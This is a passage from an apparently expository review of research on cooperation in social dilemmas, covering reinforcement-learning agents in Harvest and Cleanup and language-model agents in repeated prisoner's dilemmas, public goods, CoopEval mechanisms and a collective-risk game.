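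Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram comparing agents that fire with agents that do not. Late in training, firing earned an agent more reward whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group would have earned the most reward with seven agents that never fired.

### Harvest needs restraint, Cleanup needs work

Hughes and colleagues turned the orchard into a game called Harvest, in which the beam imposes a fine instead of a time-out, and paired it with a new game, Cleanup. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field supplied by a separate body of water that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and each episode starts with just enough waste to stop them from growing at all. Agents earn nothing for removing waste and have to leave the apples to do it.

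Harvest is a commons dilemma, where each agent has to give up a gain that would deplete a shared stock. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, where someone has to make a personal sacrifice before there is anything to share. An agent that stands still for a whole episode is therefore cooperating in Harvest but free-riding in Cleanup. Selfish learners in groups of five did badly in both games, and Hughes and colleagues improved the results by adding a preference for fairness to the reward.

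Group size matters too. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that with only two agents in Cleanup, most independent learners did divide the labour, with one agent cleaning most of the waste and the other eating nearly all the apples.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, provide more recent baselines for larger groups. They rebuilt nine such games to run on graphics processors, which cut a billion training steps in a simple game from at least 150 hours to about three. Their versions of Harvest and Cleanup have seven agents. To see how much selfishness the games tolerate, they let each agent keep a share *s* of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

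$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j .$$

With seven agents and *s* = 0.25, each agent keeps a quarter of the value of each of its apples and gives an eighth to each of the other six agents, so it gains half as much from another agent's apple as from its own. The table shows the average returns after training for five values of this ratio.

| Weight of another's reward relative to one's own | Harvest, open map | Cleanup |
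|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 1,310 |
| 1 (common reward) | 420 | 970 |

Selfish agents in Cleanup ended with no reward, but giving each agent a modest share of the others' rewards was enough to get the river cleaned. In Harvest, the same share changed almost nothing, and returns kept rising as the share grew, until all agents had a common reward. Agents in Cleanup did worse with a common reward than with a partial one, although results for the intermediate shares varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to two known problems: an agent that receives the group's total cannot easily tell which of its actions helped, and it is rewarded even if it does nothing.

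Their Schelling diagrams show that on the open Harvest map, one defector is enough to do severe damage, because eating a patch's last apple stops it from ever recovering. Yet if everyone else holds back, an agent earns more by holding back too. Universal restraint might therefore sustain itself if a group reached it. However, the defectors in this test had learned among other selfish agents, and an agent trained specifically to exploit restrained ones might do better. In Cleanup, by contrast, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough of them do, the others earn more by staying in the field.

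Selfish learners have also failed in newer work. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained plain PPO agents from eight fresh random starts, and the agents rarely cleaned in Cleanup. The study's most productive Cleanup group, whose members received a bonus when the others did well, collected 1,530 apples per episode. Two of its five agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

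### Policies written as code

A newer approach controls agents with written code instead of trained networks. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a language model wrote a Python function that chose every agent's next action. Ten agents ran the same function in Gathering or Cleanup. The model then revised the function three times, each time after receiving its code and the results. In one condition, the results included only the average reward per agent. In the other, they also included efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace (the average number of agents still in play), with a short definition of each. In both conditions, the model was told to maximise reward per agent.

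| Game and model | Feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| | Reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
| | Reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 4.58 | 0.97 | 503 |
| | Reward and social measures | 4.59 | 0.97 | 503 |
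| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 3.47 | 0.72 | 403 |
| | Reward and social measures | 3.53 | 0.84 | 453 |

The additional feedback raised all three measures in Cleanup and made little difference to efficiency in Gathering. According to Gallego, this is because the same average reward in Cleanup can result from opposite mistakes. Apples stop growing if there are too few cleaners, and cleaning loses more reward than it brings in if there are too many. Low sustainability indicates too few cleaners and low equality indicates too many, so the model can correct in the right direction. The programs fit this account. The model wrote schedules that assigned more cleaners as the waste increased when it received the social measures, but wrote fixed roles when it received only reward.

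The evidence is limited because the averages come from only three independent runs per condition, and the ranges overlap. Gemini's efficiency in Cleanup ranged from 1.16 to 2.57 with reward alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with the additional measures. Agents lose a point for cleaning in this version, so some finish below zero, which can make equality negative. The programs also had access to the full state of the game, whereas the trained networks in the earlier studies received only part of the map.

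*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) added a second level, in which a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions given to the policy-writing model and kept the changes that improved a chosen objective. With Gemini as the policy writer in Cleanup, optimising total reward gave an efficiency of 3.20 and an equality of 0.55, and the worst-off agent lost 211 points. Optimising the worst-off agent's return gave almost the same efficiency, 3.16, but equality was 0.98 and the worst-off agent gained 290 points. In three of the four runs with this second objective, the coding agent introduced a cleaning rota, and in the fourth all agents switched together between cleaning and eating. None of the four runs that optimised total reward produced either mechanism.

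A rota looks like an agreement among equals, but no agent ever had the option of breaking it. One program controls all ten, and the search evaluates what happens when all ten follow it. The public goods game described earlier, with four players, 10 tokens each and a return of 0.5 per token, shows why this matters. If one optimiser sets the same contribution *c* for everybody, each player earns

$$10 - c + 0.5 \times 4c = 10 + c,$$

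so the best choice is to contribute everything, whereas a player who controls only its own contribution does best to give nothing. In Cleanup, likewise, an agent that could edit its own copy of the program could skip its turn and let the other nine keep the water clean. Gallego accordingly describes the result as joint optimisation and not as an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The same caution applies to the high returns that Guo and colleagues obtained with a common reward, since each agent there was working for the group's total by design.

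### Learned behaviour and fixed weights

Training by reward gives unusually clear evidence of learning from consequences. The networks start out random and have not been trained on text about fairness or overfishing, so their behavior comes from the rewards and the simulated world. Researchers can also change one rule, as Perolat and colleagues did when they disabled the beam, and retrain the group from scratch.

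Unlike some pricing algorithms, most language-model agents do not learn from reward while in use, so a learning curve over thousands of training episodes does not predict what such an agent will do over ten rounds with a new partner. Training can still shape a language model's behavior beforehand. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reward to train a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in several social dilemmas. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model trained with a learning rule called Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperates, and to defect against one that always defects. This is evidence only about models with this training, which ordinary chat models have not had.

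Agents with fixed weights have also played extended versions of the two games. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in teams of five copies. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each agent carried over only its notes and a record of what it had seen. In the Cleanup version, nearly every model had fewer agents doing the work as the trials went on. In the Harvest version, every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents noted that holding back did not help them because the others took the apples anyway. Perolat and colleagues' orchard began to recover only after about 1,500 episodes of updating the agents' weights, so five trials of note-taking cannot show whether a team of language models would eventually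 stop exhausting the orchard.

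## Language-model agents in repeated social dilemmas

Because its weights usually stay fixed, a language-model agent can adapt to a partner only through its prompt.

### One round as the agent sees it

Affonso gives an example from round 7 of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In condensed form, the agent reads this:

> You will play ten rounds against the same player. In each round, you both choose J or F. If you both choose J, you each earn 3 points. If you both choose F, you each earn 1. If you choose differently, the player who chose F earns 5 and the other earns nothing. You both chose J in rounds 1 to 4. In rounds 5 and 6, you chose J and the other player chose F. What do you choose in round 7?

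The prompt never says that J is the cooperative option here. Affonso uses neutral letters and shuffles them between games, so a model cannot simply pick the option with the more agreeable name. A model can still recognise the game, though. *CoopEval* prints a reply in which Gemini 3 Flash works through the payoffs of an unnamed game, recognises the prisoner's dilemma and defects.

Any systematic change in an agent's behaviour over the rounds is in-context adaptation, but its cause can be unclear. A model may be reacting to the other player's last two moves or to the number of rounds left, and a curve of average cooperation per round does not separate the two. The curve can also fall while the agent's rule stays the same, since an agent that copies its partner's last move will cooperate less when it meets more defectors.

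### Responses to a single defection

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known test of how a model treats a partner who has defected once. The published version covers GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, all of which are now old. The first version, from May 2023, covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

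The game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the other player 0. One of the scripted opponents defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and defected in every later round, finishing with 90 points to the opponent's 10. If it had cooperated from round 2 onward, it would have earned 72 and the opponent 82. Continuing to defect therefore gained GPT-4 18 points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54.

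Other models reacted differently. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated throughout. Text-davinci-003 defected once and then cooperated again, and Claude 2 defected in eight of the ten rounds.

GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a player that always cooperates. Against the latter it earned 80 points, where constant defection would have earned 100, so it was not simply maximising its points. These results fit grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Win-stay, lose-shift would have made the same moves as GPT-4 against the player that defects once, because it switches to defection after earning 0 and then keeps defecting while each defection earns 10. But against a player that always defects, it would switch every round and defect only half the time, whereas GPT-4 defected in 90 per cent of those rounds.

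Akata and colleagues then changed the order of the options, their labels, the currency and the cover story. In the label and currency variations, both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds, except in two versions that paid in coins. Adding a single sentence telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes had much more effect. GPT-4 then began to cooperate again after the same defection, from round 3 in the 2023 version.

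Affonso measured reactions to defection in newer models by splitting the cooperation rate by the partner's previous move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso likens Claude Opus 4.6 to tit for tat and Gemini 3 Flash to grim trigger because Claude cooperates slightly more often after a defection. These figures cannot distinguish the two strategies, because both defect immediately after a defection. They differ only when the partner returns to cooperation, which is the situation Akata and colleagues set up.

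### Cooperation with and without a mechanism

*CoopEval* compares four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Four of its six agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The other two run on Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (working through the problem in text before answering) and one without. Every prompt instructs the agent to maximise its own points. The agents play in every possible combination, three times each.

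There are four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma pays 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 otherwise.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one point, and every contributed point pays half a point to each player.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 always pays, until both are at 2.
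- In the trust game, both players move at once. An investor decides whether to add 4 dollars to the 1 dollar already invested, and a trustee who quadruples the money decides whether to share it equally. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.

In single rounds with no further arrangement, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, was the exception. It cooperated about half the time, but kept its point in about 80 per cent of public goods games.

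Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before.

Mediation lets agents delegate their move to a third party, the mediator. Each agent proposes a rule for the mediator, the agents vote on the proposals, and each decides whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule is for the mediator to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Under this rule, a player who delegates earns 2 points if the other player also delegates, and never cooperates with a defector.

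Contracts attach payments to actions and take effect only if every player signs. Suppose a contract requires anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma to give the other player 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point from mutual defection, where the two payments cancel out. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the other player does.

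The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The values are not cooperation rates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
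| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

*CoopEval* proves that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation among selfish players, although repetition and reputation do so only if another round is likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In practice, repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the public goods game, where a player cannot withhold a contribution from one free-rider without also hurting the third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before they had seen any other player defect.

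Contracts produced the highest collective return, but individual returns were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Contract payments move points between players, and Claude sometimes agreed to terms that left it worse off.

### When partners change

The average falls from 0.59 with repetition to 0.32 with reputation, a larger drop than theory would suggest. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2, so the condition for indirect reciprocity, *qb* > *c*, holds as long as agents know a partner's record more than half the time. Here they always see the recent part of it.

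The agents defected against recent defectors 80 to 100 per cent of the time, as a discriminator would. Contrary to what the theory assumes, however, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, when agents saw only their partner's own record, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent lowered the rescaled payoff from 0.54 to 0.32, whereas repeated-game theory predicts a rise.

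Giving agents the fuller record did not help either, and payoffs in the trust and public goods games were clearly lower with it. Theorists want this record because it distinguishes a justified refusal to cooperate from free-riding. *CoopEval* suggests that models may handle long histories badly. By round 10, the prompt contains a branching list of who played whom, with earlier matches nested inside later ones.

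### Public goods, round by round

*CoopEval* reports no round-by-round curves, but two other experiments provide them for public goods games. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues ran one of these for *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), using FAIRGAME, a program that runs games between language models from a written specification. Three agents on the same model (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large or GPT-4o) played ten rounds and knew how many there would be. In each round an agent either contributed 10 points or kept them, and the program multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing it.

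Cooperation started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent, declined, and then collapsed in the final rounds. It was generally higher with a larger multiplier, and it fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than in English. The three agents also became more alike as the game went on, so the decline came mostly from all of them starting to keep their points, not from one agent persistently free-riding while the other two contributed. These averages combine very different prompts, and agents instructed to be selfish contributed in at most about 2 per cent of cases.

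In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), agents play 20-round games in which they can contribute 0 to 10 points each round. In the two-player version, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, with instructions to favour the common good, their own payoff, or neither. GPT-4o's and Claude's contributions were fairly steady. In the experiment without written reasoning, GPT-4o's contributions rose when its prompt was neutral or favoured the common good, but declined when it was told to favour its own payoff. Llama 4's contributions dropped sharply towards the end, whatever the prompt.

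The experiment mainly tested whether a model plays differently if it believes it is facing itself. An agent that expects a copy to make the same choice has a reason to contribute. Long and Teplica told the models that they faced either "another AI agent" or, falsely, the same model. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt gave the model's own name, in games where both players had the same instruction.

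| Model | Common good, first experiment | Common good, second | Selfish, first experiment | Selfish, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

For the second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning before the move. Most of the effect vanished, and the result under the selfish instruction changed sign for two models. In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. Claude with the common-good instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told the others' identity, the reverse of its earlier result. The name clearly affected some models, even in the first round, before there was any history to adapt to. But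 these results do not support a general claim that models favour, or distrust, their own copies.

### Is it the model, the prompt or the game?

Several papers report that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. The best known is *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven models played a public goods game for 15 rounds. According to Long and Teplica, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often free-rode, while models without reasoning largely cooperated.

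Affonso's results show no consistent trend towards selfishness in newer models. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano). Over a similar period, cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8 per cent (Gemini 3), and Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated in 69 to 71.5 per cent of rounds. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4 per cent of rounds, so size may explain part of the OpenAI decline. All these models received the same kind of prompt, so the differences between them are hard to dismiss. But the comparison is uneven, because Affonso tested the frontier models only against scripted strategies, once per combination, while most of the smaller models also played one another.

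Reasoning by itself seems a weak explanation for differences in cooperation between models. *CoopEval* ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and its average payoff under repetition was 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. In single rounds, both versions almost always defected. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in other ways. *CoopEval* speculates that companies now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which would also explain why the older GPT-4o stands out.

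Whether a model cooperates depends a great deal on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defect in *CoopEval*'s single-round games but cooperate in more than half of all rounds in Affonso's repeated games. In *CoopEval*'s own repeated prisoner's dilemma, both earned about 80 per cent of the available gain from cooperation, although they were instructed to maximise their own points. Calling these models selfish or cooperative based on only one kind of game would be misleading, because both results are consistent with a player that responds to the chance of future rounds.

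Prompts can override much of this. A selfish instruction nearly eliminated contributions in FAIRGAME, while Affonso's prompt does not specify an aim, so the model must supply its own. A cooperation rate for "GPT-5" or "Claude" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the game, the aim stated in the prompt and the partner.

### Inferring a strategy from the moves

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the strategy behind an agent's moves. They generated prisoner's dilemma games played using four known strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. The training data paired each move with the outcome of the previous round, and some of it included a 5 per cent error rate. The best classifier, a neural network that reads the moves in order, identified the strategy correctly in about 94 per cent of the games with that error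 rate.

The researchers then gave the classifier games played by language models and kept only the cases where it assigned more than 90 per cent probability to one strategy. It identified win-stay, lose-shift in 46.5 per cent of cases for Llama 3.1 405B and 34.1 per cent for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cases were split mainly between always cooperating (31.7 per cent) and win-stay, lose-shift (29.6 per cent). No strategy clearly led for Mistral Large. The shares also varied with the language of the prompt, and unconditional defection was most common in Arabic.

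A classifier that is accurate on known strategies may still mislabel language models. If both players cooperate for ten rounds, tit for tat, always cooperate and win-stay, lose-shift make identical moves. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues recognise this and assign every label that fits, so their percentages show how often each label fits and can count the same moves more than once. The classifier also has no category for grim trigger, which never forgives a defection. In the experiment of Akata and colleagues, GPT-4's response to a single defection would fit win-stay, lose-shift perfectly, although its play against a constant defector rules that strategy out. Some of the play labelled win-stay, lose-shift may therefore be a refusal to forgive.

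The paper also treats the numbers in its prisoner's dilemma as rewards in some places and as penalties in others. Switching between these readings reverses which option is cooperative. The labels given to the classifier are consistent with penalties, but some models may have read the numbers as rewards, as the researchers suspect Claude 3.5 Haiku did in Vietnamese.

### Curve shapes and the last round

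Four patterns of cooperation recur across these experiments: it stays near zero throughout, stays high to the end, declines gradually, or holds up until it drops suddenly in the last round or two.

GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate is the most clearly steady, staying below 2.7 per cent in every round of Affonso's games. GPT-4 in self-play is also steady, but it almost always cooperates. A steady rate is weak evidence of whether a model is responding to its incentives, which the collective-risk game tests more directly.

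Cooperation typically declines gradually in the FAIRGAME public goods groups, as it does in experiments with people. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate also falls, from nearly 100 per cent in round 1 to 56.9 per cent in round 10. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, since people typically cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. A simpler explanation is that Claude could be responding to its partners' previous moves in round 10 just as it did in earlier rounds, without adjusting for the end of the game. A model that cooperates 92.8 per cent of the time after cooperation and 4.5 per cent after defection would reach 56.9 per cent if about 59 per cent of its partners had cooperated in round 9, which is plausible because some partners were scripted to defect.

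Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate starts at 86.9 per cent, stays above 54 per cent through round 9 and falls to zero in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate also falls to zero in round 10. A change in the partners' behaviour is unlikely to cause so complete a drop in one round, so the cause is almost certainly the stated length of the game. Theory treats this kind of late defection as a sign of strategic play, though it is only the first step of backward induction.

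Details of the prompt can also affect whether cooperation drops in the last round. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, Qwen3 defected in the last round. In their second, which reworded the instructions and did not ask for reasoning, Qwen3 did not defect in the last round, while Llama 4 did under every instruction. Akata and colleagues found no change in GPT-4's behavior in the last round or when they varied the probability of another round.

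## Whether steady cooperation shows adaptation

A model that contributes the same amount every round may be responding to its incentives each time or following a fixed pattern. To tell these apart, Huynh and colleagues varied the incentives in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. They ran 3,950 games with five language models, including some where contributing benefits the group and some where it only wastes money.

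### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 to study how groups decide about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all six contributions. The target is 120 units, half of the group's wealth. If the pool reaches it, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If the pool falls short, a single lottery for the whole group destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. Players never get their contributions back. The fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

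If player *i* contributes $x_i$ in total and the pool ends at *X*, the player's expected payoff is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} 40 - x_i & \text{if } X \ge 120,\\ (1-p)(40 - x_i) & \text{if } X < 120.\end{cases}$$

Units beyond the target buy nothing, and neither do units paid into a pool that falls short. The group does best, then, by giving either exactly 120 or nothing at all. If it gives 120, the players keep 20 units each on average. If it gives nothing, each expects 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is better when

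$$20 > 40(1-p), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 0.5 .$$

Players who give nothing expect 36 units each when the risk is 0.1 but only 4 when it is 0.9, so giving up 20 units for safety is not worthwhile at the lower risk.

The same threshold applies to individual incentives. Suppose the pool would reach exactly 120. A player who withdraws makes the group miss the target and has an expected payoff of 40(1 − *p*), so contributing is a best response only if $x_i$ is at most 40*p*. Six contributions of that size can add up to 120 only if *p* is at least 0.5. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing, even at high risk, because one player can add at most 40 units and cannot reach the target alone.

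The game also has two situations in which a contribution costs the giver money and helps nobody. In one, the risk is zero. In the other, the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. A model that keeps contributing in either situation is not responding to the stakes.

### What the models contributed

Huynh and colleagues first ran self-play at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1, with ten games per level. In each prompt, they gave the player the rules and every past contribution, but not the running total. They also called the pool a "climate account", mentioned the equal split twice and gave the player no personal goal. The table shows the average contribution per player at four risk levels and the results over all eleven.

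| Model | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | Games reaching target | Attainable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | – | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
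| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the five models contributed about the fair share at every positive risk, and a slightly different four also contributed when the risk was zero. Huynh and colleagues call a contribution that barely changes with the stakes a default. The term describes only the behaviour, not the reasoning behind it. GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution differed between no risk and some risk, but was the same at 10 per cent as at 90 per cent.

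People respond to the size of the risk. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. They also had another reason to contribute. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later human study with the same basic game, reports that the money from successful groups in the original experiment paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

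Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, so success rates alone don't distinguish them. But Gemini players kept 20 units on average, while Grok players kept 5. Grok's groups typically reached the 120-unit target around round 7, and each player then contributed another 13 units.

Qwen failed in the opposite way. It gave 2 units in 99 per cent of its decisions in the first nine rounds, but 95 per cent of its players gave nothing in the last round. Only 2 of its 110 games reached the target, but all 110 would have if every player had repeated its ninth-round move. At a risk of 0.9, Qwen and Grok players each had an expected payoff of about 2 units, half of what it would have been if nobody had contributed.

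Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that most human groups in Milinski's experiment also missed the target by a small margin. But Qwen's groups narrowly missed it at every risk level, including those where the target was not worth reaching.

### Changing the prompt

The prompt could have produced the default. It stated that the group "must" reach the target, and an agent with no other goal might reasonably treat that as an instruction. Huynh and colleagues tested this with a neutral version that removed the climate language and described 120 as a threshold that affects the outcome. A third version kept the neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

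| Model | Original, *p* = 0 | Neutral, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.1 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

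Neutral wording changed little at zero risk, so the word "must" was not the main cause of the pointless contributions. Stating the goal nearly eliminated them for Claude and Gemini and cut Qwen's by about three quarters. With a stated goal, GPT-5.6 Luna also came close to the group's best policy, giving little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Its flat curve under the original prompt was therefore not due to a lack of ability.

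In the goal test, Huynh and colleagues used only one phrasing and did not try telling players to maximise the group's payoff. The change at zero risk may therefore have come from having any explicit goal, or from having a selfish one.

Under other changes to the prompt, the averages were more stable than the failures. Two rewordings that kept every rule changed the average contributions of four models by at most 1 unit, but the second lowered Grok's from 35.1 to 20.6. Removing the two mentions of an equal split raised Qwen's average from 18.4 to 34.8. Its groups then reached the target in all 30 games instead of none, but its expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2 because the players contributed far more than needed. Between 41 and 100 per cent of Qwen players gave nothing in the last round, depending on the prompt.

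### Correct answers and unchanged play

A model might contribute when the risk is low because it cannot work out which choice has the higher payoff. To check this, Huynh and colleagues repeated some of the self-play games and asked one player questions in rounds 1, 5 and 10. They sent each question as a separate call and kept the answers out of the game. All five models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly.

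In a harder question, the player had to say whether giving 2 units every round and reaching the target had a higher average payoff than giving nothing all game and missing it. Claude was right every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. At low risk these three almost always answered that giving nothing paid more, and at high risk they mostly answered the opposite. Yet the same players contributed almost the same amount at both ends of the range, averaging 20.1 units at a risk of 0.1 and 20.3 at 0.9. At every risk level, Qwen answered that giving nothing paid more, but the player who gave that answer contributed 18 units in every game.

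The question was easier than choosing a move because it laid out two complete plans with their outcomes, whereas a player has to think of the alternatives and predict the others' reactions. The request for a move also asked only for the decision, which may have discouraged models from calculating first. Under these prompts, the models' answers did not match their play, but this does not show that a model knew its best move and ignored it.

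### The reply from risk aversion

All these calculations assume that players care about average payoffs. A cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40, even though the gamble is worth 36 on average. Economists often describe such caution with the utility function $w^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where *w* is final wealth and a higher γ means stronger risk aversion. For γ below 1, the player prefers the certain 20 if

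$$20^{1-\gamma} \ge (1-p)\,40^{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \gamma \ge 1 - \log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At a risk of 0.1, γ must be at least 0.85. For a player with γ of 1 or more, ending with nothing is so bad that any positive risk justifies paying the fair share. Strong risk aversion could therefore produce the same contribution at every positive risk. It would also fit the correct answers, because the question asked about average cash, not which plan the player preferred.

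Risk aversion cannot explain why Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok contributed at zero risk under the original prompt. At zero risk, a player is certain to end with 20 by contributing and 40 by not contributing, so anyone who wants more money would choose not to contribute, however cautious they are. Concern for the other players does not explain the contributions either, since the others gain nothing from them.

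Strong risk aversion could still explain why GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk and the fair share at every positive risk. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern once they had a stated goal. But when the prompt stated the goal, Luna gave only 7.7 units at a risk of 0.1, so a fixed, strong aversion to risk does not explain all of its play.

### Fixed partners

Self-play cannot show how a model responds to partners unlike itself. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed one model with five scripted players, without telling it that they were scripted. The five always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average, which in practice also meant always giving 2. The researchers ran each combination at five risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

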